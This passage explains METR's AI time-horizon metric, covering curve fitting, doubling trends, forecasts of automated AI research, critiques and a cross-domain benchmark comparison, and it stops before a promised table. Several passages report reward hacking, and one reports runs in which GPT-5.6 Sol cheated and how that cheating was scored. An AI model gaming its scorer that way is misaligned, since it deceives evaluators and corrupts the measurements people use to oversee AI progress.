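# AI time horizons in different domains and the forecasting of automated AI research

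## What a time horizon measures and how a forecast is made from it

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a competent professional two hours. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated time horizons for models released since 2019 and found that they had doubled about every seven months.

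Forecasters use the trend to estimate when AI research will be automated, meaning when AI systems will do the work of AI researchers and engineers. Kwa and colleagues identify computing power and researchers' time as the main inputs to AI development, so they expect progress to speed up once AI systems can do the researchers' work.

METR measures tasks by human working time because ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to compare models, usually cover a narrow range of difficulty. At first every model fails a benchmark, and a few years later the best models pass nearly all of it, so no single benchmark can track a decade of progress. David Rein, who co-wrote the METR paper, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the team wanted one scale for the whole period, from questions that take a person seconds to machine-learning projects that take a working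 day. He also had a more speculative reason. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can solve, yet they struggled with errands a little harder than booking a flight. He thought the time a task takes someone who already has the expertise might better reflect the number of steps it requires.

### Timing humans and fitting a curve

The measurement starts with a task suite, which is a fixed set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people attempting most of them. For each task they took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. They left out failed attempts because people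 often gave up out of boredom or because they lacked the right background. When a task had no usable time, a researcher estimated one. Estimates are common for the longest tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI system about eight times on every task, with the same tools the humans had. A program scored each run, and the team converted the scores into passes and fails, using human performance as the threshold.

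Success falls as tasks get longer. To summarise the fall, the team fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve is easiest to handle in log-odds: the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%. Log-odds of 1.39 correspond to 80%, because 80 to 20 is four to one and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. With task length in base-2 logarithms, the form that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use, the curve is:

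log-odds of success = β × [log₂(time horizon) − log₂(task length)]

The term in brackets is the number of doublings between the time horizon and the task's length. It is zero when the task is exactly as long as the horizon, and predicted success is then 50%. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. A fitting program finds the horizon and β that best match each AI system's record of passes and fails.

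Take a system with a time horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.6. For 80% success the log-odds must reach 1.39, so the bracket must equal 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or 2.31. The task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than the horizon, and since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. The same curve gives these values:

| Task length (human time) | Doublings from the horizon | Log-odds | Predicted success |
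|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.3 shorter | 1.99 | 88% |
| 20 minutes | 2.3 shorter | 1.39 | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 1 shorter | 0.60 | 65% |
| 100 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 1 longer | −0.60 | 35% |
| 400 minutes | 2 longer | −1.20 | 23% |

The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm, which can differ between papers. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the 80% horizon as the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/β), where β refers to natural logarithms. The curve in the table has a β of about 0.87 on that scale, or about 0.6 in base 2. Using 0.6 in the formula would wrongly give an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes.

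A β near 0.6 per doubling is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69. The gap differs under other methods. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers human task times from model performance, puts the 80% horizon of the leading systems at roughly 40 minutes and the 50% horizon at about two hours. The choice of success level changes the length of the horizon considerably but has very little effect on the trend. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

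The 80% horizon also depends partly on how a model does on the hardest tasks. Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, explained in a note for METR (2026) that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the results on easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR's March note found that, for recent models, other reasonable curve shapes lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Horizons at much higher reliability are impractical to measure, although some work is only worth handing to a machine at 98% reliability or better. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

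### What the number leaves open

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long the AI system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which METR keeps its results, AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on an individual task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer or a new hire, who lacks the background of an established employee. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR counts a thousand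 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Toby Ord found in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute of work explained METR's data well. Under that assumption, a system with a 100-minute horizon would complete 25% of 200-minute tasks, compared with 35% under the logistic curve above. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Both interpretations are open to the objection in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the curve compares different tasks and does not follow a system through any one of them. If some tasks carry a high constant risk and others a low one, the average risk will appear to fall with length even though it is constant within each task. Measuring how the risk changes within a task requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

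The slope β also determines how far a given improvement moves the horizon. If a new model gains 0.3 in log-odds at every length, its success rate on 100-minute tasks rises from 50% to 57%. Its horizon grows from 100 to 141 minutes if β is 0.6, but to 800 minutes if β is 0.1. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, illustrates this effect in a diagram and reports a comparatively shallow slope in its own data. As β approaches zero, task length stops measuring difficulty and the time horizon means little.

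Even on METR's software tasks, where task length predicts AI success well overall, multiplying the time horizon by the same amount may not always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, refitted the data for 26 AI systems and let task difficulty vary freely with the time humans need. They found that difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason for caution about any straight line on a time-horizon chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

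### From a trend to a date

Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizon of each leading model against its release date, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, the calendar time it takes the best available time horizon to double. They estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A forecaster who assumes that the doubling time will hold needs only two more numbers, the present horizon and a threshold that stands for the capability in question:

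time to the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

The paper's appendix gives an example forecast that starts from o1, an OpenAI model released in December 2024 with a time horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 218 days. The threshold is one month of human work, or 167 working hours, which Kwa and colleagues chose partly because a new employee begins to be useful after about that long. That is 10,020 minutes, about 257 times o1's horizon, so reaching it takes almost exactly eight doublings (log₂ 257 ≈ 8). Eight doublings take 4.8 years, which puts the one-month horizon in the autumn of 2029. Later forecasters have set their own thresholds, some much longer.

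If the doubling time is really 436 days, twice the estimate, the wait becomes 9.6 years and the forecast slips by 4.8 years. If o1's horizon is really 19.5 minutes, half the estimate, the model needs one more doubling and the forecast slips by 218 days. This example is historical, since the best systems on METR's chart have passed 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its own measurements unreliable. The same arithmetic applies from any starting point, but an underestimated doubling time delays the forecast less when the threshold is nearer. From a horizon of 16 hours, one month is only 3.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, the forecast then slips by a little over a year if the doubling time is really twice as long, and by four months if the horizon is really half as long.

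Forecasters therefore need to distinguish a series' level, which is how long the horizon is today, from its growth rate, which is how fast the horizon lengthens. METR is much more certain of the growth rate. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI raises the horizons of all models together without making the trend much steeper. According to METR's March note, the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction and is the largest source of error in the horizons of individual models.

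The extrapolation rule doesn't show whether the growth rate will last. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's results. All four matched the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues expected the growth rate to change. Limits on computing power could slow growth, while better training for long tasks could speed it up. AI systems that contribute to AI research could also speed it up, and Kwa and colleagues thought such contributions were likely once horizons reached tens of hours.

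### Whose horizon to extrapolate

Most of the tasks so far have been software tasks, but the method needs only tasks, human completion times and success rates. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), for instance, fits METR's formula to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The results depend heavily on the domain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observes that estimated horizons can vary by many orders of magnitude with the task. Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years if both domains advance at METR's original rate.

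AI research combines several such domains. A researcher writes code, does mathematics, runs experiments, reads figures, writes up results and decides what to try next. Rein said METR concentrated on software because its most serious concerns about AI depend on software skills, because developers were putting most of their effort into software, and because a program can check the answers. Those are good reasons to measure software first, but software may not represent research as a whole. Critics such as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do on real research tasks inside the laboratories. A forecast of automated AI research therefore needs an anchor domain, the domain whose horizon and doubling time the forecaster extrapolates.

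Forecasters could use the trend from the domain where time horizons are growing fastest, on the view that developers will soon apply the methods that worked there to other domains. They could use software, because coding is a large part of AI research and systems that automate it would help with the rest. They could use the slowest-growing domain, since a research project needs all its parts and is held up by any that AI cannot yet do. Or they could combine domains, weighting each kind of task by its share of the work and by how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another.

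## Software engineering: METR's own task suite

Most forecasters extrapolate METR's software series. Its tasks come from three collections that cover different lengths of work. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. It supplied 97 of the 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used in 2025. The HCAST tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a Python script that does it.

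RE-Bench added seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one, the solver receives a damaged language model and has to recover as much of its performance as possible. Kwa and colleagues wrote the remaining 66 tasks themselves. These "software atomic actions" (SWAA), such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take between one and 30 seconds. The team needed tasks this short to measure the earliest models, since GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. The suite has few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes, so it measures horizons in that range poorly.

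### How METR timed people and ran the models

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. On RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours and told them to score as high as they could. It used the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark for AI systems. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks with a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds, which is longer than a two-second task itself takes.

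The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. METR's contractors would have had a time horizon of about an hour and a half if it had been computed the same way as for the models. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because contractors could often earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up on a hard task and moving to one that suited them better.

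METR has since reduced the number of runs from about eight per task to six. According to METR's results page, the team first adjusts the software around a model on a small separate set of tasks, then launches roughly a thousand runs on the main suite. People and language models check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended, and reviewers rescore any runs that contain it. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that large families of similar tasks don't dominate the result.

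The tasks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Kwa and colleagues point out that a program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much judgment they can require. No task involves working with or against other agents, few involve a tight budget, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment also changes only when the solver changes it.

The solver also needs little background knowledge of the project. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Five small issues cannot establish that the same ratios hold for longer work, but if they did, a 16-hour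 time horizon would correspond to about one to three hours of a maintainer's time.

### How new tasks changed the trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) first reported a doubling time of about seven months, but there were early signs of faster growth. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, was above the long-run trend. In an earlier version of the paper, growth since 2023, measured without the SWAA tasks, was within 11% of the long-run rate, but in the current version it is about 20% faster. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025, because that period included only seven leading models.

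In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had not yet passed its quality checks when the original paper came out, removed 15, and changed the definition or the human time of 53 more. Many of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. METR then estimated new horizons for 14 models. The doubling time over the full series did not change, but the recent trend became noticeably faster:

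| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figure for the full series combines old and new measurements, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. The figure for the period since 2023 changed because the estimates moved at both ends. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. The gap between them therefore grew from 5.7 to 6.5 doublings, although neither model had changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it says happens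 when a team updates a suite without rigid selection criteria. METR also moved its evaluations to different software, but that had much less effect.

Even within software engineering, the doubling time depends on which tasks are in the suite and how long people are estimated to need for them. Kwa and colleagues saw a larger discrepancy when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suspect that the time labels caused the difference. Annotators had estimated how long an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code would need, and these estimates were too low for contractors working on the easiest bugs. Weak models therefore received horizons that were too short, which made the trend too steep.

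METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on March 3, 2026. The program had penalized large values of the slope β, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, which made the strongest models' horizons too long. The error also tended to make the weakest models' horizons too short. According to METR's March note, the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table predate the fix. Because the error exaggerated the gap between weak and strong models, the recent doubling times are probably a little too short.

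*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 it had too few tasks that models failed. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The enlarged suite has none longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February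 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. The shortage of hard tasks left a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

At the edge of the suite, the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst treats the data. METR's March note contains several reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6:

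| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Using one slope β for all AI systems | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks with public solutions | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

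Oddly, a model can get a shorter horizon by doing better on short tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length, because there are too few hard tasks to constrain it.

Leaving out the handful of RE-Bench tasks moves the estimate by almost five hours, which is nearly all of the effect of leaving out the public tasks. On four of these tasks, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said no. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems, which is what the RE-Bench tasks are.

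In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart. It gave the model a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the limit of what it considers reliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected to the alarm that followed. He points out that the suite lacks hard enough tasks only if a 50% success rate is acceptable, and that many of its tasks would still challenge a model that had to succeed 80% of the time. The March note supports him, since it puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at only a little over an hour. But a series of 80% horizons would be less useful than it sounds, because they depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

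In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. As a rough illustration of how much the scoring can matter, suppose that a model succeeds honestly on half its runs at a given length and cheats on another tenth. Counting the cheating as success raises the rate from 50% to 60%, a gain of 0.41 in log-odds. If the gain is the same at every length and β is 0.6, the horizon becomes 1.6 times as long. In that case, how cheating is scored affects the horizon more than the March correction did.

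New long tasks would solve the problem, but they require a lot of skilled work. Three successful human attempts at an eight-hour task take 24 hours, not counting failed attempts, and three at a one-month task take about 500 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

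### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve rests on an assumption that matters as much for short tasks as for long ones: every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested it in October 2026 by replacing the logarithm of task length with a flexible function f, which they estimated from the data:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ task length)

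Here α is the ability of a particular AI system, while β and f are the same for all 26 systems. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and difficulty can rise or stay flat but not fall as tasks get longer. If METR's assumption were correct, f would be a straight line, and it is nearly straight outside the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

They then fitted a more detailed model in which each of the 228 tasks has its own difficulty, estimated from the AI systems' results, and a whole family of tasks can be harder than its length suggests. This model also allows for dependence between repeated runs by one system on the same task. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. The flat stretch appeared in this model too.

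To check that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. On all 12 measures of accuracy, both of their models beat a version of METR's straight-line curve with a single shared slope, which predicts better than the version METR publishes. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of these systems fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems the three methods gave almost the same curves, so the flat stretch has little effect on the figures for 2026 models.

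One possible cause is time spent on overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of METR's recordings of its contractors and found that, on 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If overhead takes up a large part of the recorded time, the total is a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

Nguyen and Fithian's results don't suggest that the growth since 2023 is partly an illusion, even though most of the GPT-4 generation falls in the flat stretch, where horizons grow easily. When they rescaled their estimates of each system's ability (α) to METR's units, the values were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to those horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons were. Each system's result depends on the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only part of it. METR's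 chart therefore seems to track software ability well, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

Longer tasks are more of a concern. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks beyond the present 30-hour limit, where difficulty could rise more slowly or more quickly. Forecasts that extrapolate to a month of work depend on that unmeasured part of the curve.

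### Uncertain human times

The human times contain large errors. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. For example, a task writer reports in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data listed the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

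METR's standard analysis treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from November 29, 2026, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

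Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 does not change the doubling time, because it shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart by 1.2 doublings and leaves the slope unchanged. With a doubling time of 131 days, that shift moves a forecast date about five months earlier or later.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the slope. If the best contractors tended to take the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter. The author has asked METR for the data needed to test this. The post has not been peer reviewed, and its author says AI wrote practically all the code. However, the code is public, and the conclusion agrees with METR's own view that it is more certain of the trend than of any single horizon.

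The disagreement is larger at 80% reliability. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, while the alternative curves in METR's March note mostly made them even longer.

### Criticism of the tasks and the contractors

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time horizon series provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems will soon replace knowledge workers. One of his complaints concerns the people METR timed. The HCAST team used 140 engineers, recruited mainly through the professional network of METR's employees, and he calculates that this left about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, so slower work earned more.

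METR did pay extra for speed, and Kwa and colleagues had the opposite worry, that contractors gave up too early. Witkin is right that three people from one network are a poor sample of all software engineers. The trend, though, depends on whether the errors differ between short and long tasks. Even if every human time were wrong by the same factor of ten, the trend would shift by 3.3 doublings, a little under two years at METR's original rate.

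He also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. From the contamination ratings in the original HCAST paper, he estimates that around a third of the HCAST tasks in the 2025 suite have public solutions. According to METR's March note, 34 of the 228 tasks in the current suite (15%) have public instructions and solutions. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. This is a good reason to distrust the Opus 4.6 figure, but not the trend before it.

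Witkin's strongest point is that the tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 factors that make work messy, such as a changing environment or a lack of clear feedback. Witkin notes that no model in their paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is little guide to current systems. On realism in general, METR replies that messiness lowered success at any given task length, but that models improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

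That reply is only a partial answer, because a program can score the results of even the messiest tasks in the suite. Naam argues that any benchmark of this kind favours clear-cut tasks over the work people actually do. Kwa and colleagues partly concede this. They found little sign of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but could not rule out that progress is meaningfully slower across the full range of a software engineer's work.

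## Nine benchmarks on one time scale: METR's comparison of July 2025

METR's software suite can't show whether AI systems improve as quickly at other kinds of work. To find out, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng took scores that other groups had published on nine benchmarks and converted them into time horizons for METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). The benchmarks cover science questions, contest mathematics, programming, computer use, video and driving. METR's results page still refers readers to this comparison for domains outside software, but the comparison's figures describe the best models of early 2025, when METR's software horizon was about 100 minutes. That horizon has since passed 16 hours.

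### From published scores to horizons

A benchmark qualified if it had some information about how long its tasks take people and public scores for many leading AI systems. Most public leaderboards give only one percentage for the whole benchmark, whereas METR knows which tasks in its own suite each system passed.

Where METR had scores for individual tasks, or for groups of tasks of similar difficulty, it used maximum-likelihood estimation to find the horizon and slope β that make the observed scores most probable. LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems, which is enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope.

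An overall score alone can't determine both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. A system could score 70% with a moderate horizon and a steep curve, or with a much longer horizon and a shallow curve. When only an overall score was available, METR assumed a slope (β) of 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that reproduced the score. The program predicted the chance of success on every task at a trial horizon, compared the average with the real score, and tried a longer horizon if the prediction was too low. Only one horizon fits, because the predicted score always rises with the horizon.

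OSWorld, which tests whether a system can operate a desktop computer, illustrates the calculation. Epoch AI reports that people take a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeed on about 73% of them, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. METR lengthened the human times to allow for the failures, which turns 112 seconds into about 155. A score of 40% is a log-odds of −0.41, and dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68. If every task took 155 seconds, the horizon would therefore be 0.68 doublings shorter than that, or about 97 seconds. METR's own calculation used the whole spread of task lengths.

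The adjustment for human failure divides the time a task takes by the share of people who succeed. This gives the total time spent if one person after another tries until somebody succeeds. A 30-minute task that half of people fail therefore counts as an hour. METR made this adjustment for OSWorld and for two sets of contest mathematics problems, but not for its own suite, where it ignores failed attempts. METR acknowledges that this may make its software horizons look short compared with the others.

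The other correction is for lucky guesses. A system that knows half the answers on a test with four choices per question, and guesses the rest, scores 62.5% on average. METR added a term for chance accuracy to the curve so that a system gets no credit for correct guesses. The term is one divided by the number of choices on multiple-choice tests, and zero on tests where the system writes its own answer.

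METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models on it, because a time horizon then means too little to report. At a β of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a β of 0.6. A system that passes half of one-hour tasks would therefore pass 27% of 16-hour tasks at a β of 0.25 and 8% at 0.6.

Video-MME, a set of questions about videos of up to an hour, failed the test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in those groups are one minute and 42 minutes, β is only about 0.15. The predicted success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any in the benchmark.

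To estimate doubling times, METR kept only the models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model and fitted a continuous piecewise-linear trend to them. It then measured how quickly the trend rose between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each benchmark's task lengths. The growth rates are therefore measured mostly within the range of real tasks, although many of the individual horizons are extrapolations beyond it.

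### Similar growth at very different levels

METR reports most of its results as ranges for groups of benchmarks, so the table below gives the group's range where a benchmark has no figure of its own. The range for coding, mathematics and question answering starts at 50 minutes in METR's summary and at 30 minutes in its conclusion. The SWE-bench Verified row uses the wider range because the summary does not list that benchmark. The doubling time in that row comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original announcement.

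| Benchmark | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite (software and research tasks) | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | Contractors' times, with estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports) | 30 to 200+ minutes | under 3 months | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months | Kwa's typical times on similar problems |
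| MATH (contest problems) | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months | Kwa's timed attempts at a sample |
| Mock AIME (harder contest problems) | 50 to 200+ minutes | about 3 months | Kwa's estimate from the exam's time limit |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months | Average of two experts' estimates per question |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | roughly 0.5 to 5 minutes | similar to software | Public recordings of people doing the tasks |
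| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) | roughly 0.5 to 5 minutes | similar to software | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failure |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving software | 0.69 × average driving time between disengagements | about 20 months | Distance driven, at assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | excluded | excluded | Length of the video |

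The horizons for the two computer-use benchmarks follow from METR's statement that they were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. In driving, a disengagement is a moment when the driver has to take over. If the risk of a disengagement is constant, the chance of driving without one falls to 50% after 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the average interval between disengagements.

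Over the range of doubling times from 2 to 6 months, a horizon's growth in a year varies from 64-fold to fourfold. Tesla's rate of 0.6 doublings a year means growth of about 1.5 times. A system with a 100-minute horizon needs 6.6 doublings to reach one working month (167 hours), the threshold METR used in its original forecast. That takes 13 months at the fastest of these rates, a little over three years at six months per doubling, and 11 years at Tesla's rate.

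Computer use shows that a domain's time horizon can be short even while it grows quickly. METR put the best computer-use horizons of March 2025 about 50 times below those in other domains, and found that they trailed the software and reasoning benchmarks by around two years. These figures are consistent, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take 22 months at four months each. If that pace had held, computer use would have reached each level about two years after the software and reasoning benchmarks. METR concluded that systems that could then replace people for only seconds or minutes in some domains might reach horizons of days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to an eight-hour day takes 7.9 doublings, or 2.6 to 4.6 years at four to seven months each. Reaching a 40-hour week within five years would require a doubling time of less than six months.

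METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, meaning that no horizon was clearly taking longer and longer to double. This finding is limited because most of the series cover only a few years, and the only domains with short horizons were the two kinds of computer use.

The last column is the weakest part of the table because three of the series depend on Kwa's own working speed or judgment. To estimate times for MATH, he built a small app and answered questions without a calculator until he had four examples at each of five difficulty levels, getting 24 out of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used his times on comparable problems from when he was preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for easy ones, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. If he is uniformly faster than a typical professional, the doubling time is unaffected. Misjudging the ratio of times between easy and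 hard problems would matter more, because the slope β depends on that ratio.

*BRIDGE*, from February 2026, proposes a way to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. It estimates task difficulty from the results of many AI models, calibrates those estimates against tasks with known human times, and predicts human times for the rest. This would be cheaper and less dependent on one person's speed. But it assumes that difficulty for AI relates to human time in the same way on the new benchmark as on the old ones, and Video-MME shows that this is sometimes false.

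### What the assumed slope does to the growth rate

METR checked its fallback method, which assumes a β of 0.6, on benchmarks for which it also had detailed results. On METR's own software suite, horizons estimated from overall scores alone were always within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%. This was a favourable test, because 0.6 is the average β on that suite.

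The growth rate is more sensitive. Suppose again that every task in a benchmark takes a person 155 seconds, and that the best score rises from 40% to 90%. The horizons then depend on β as follows:

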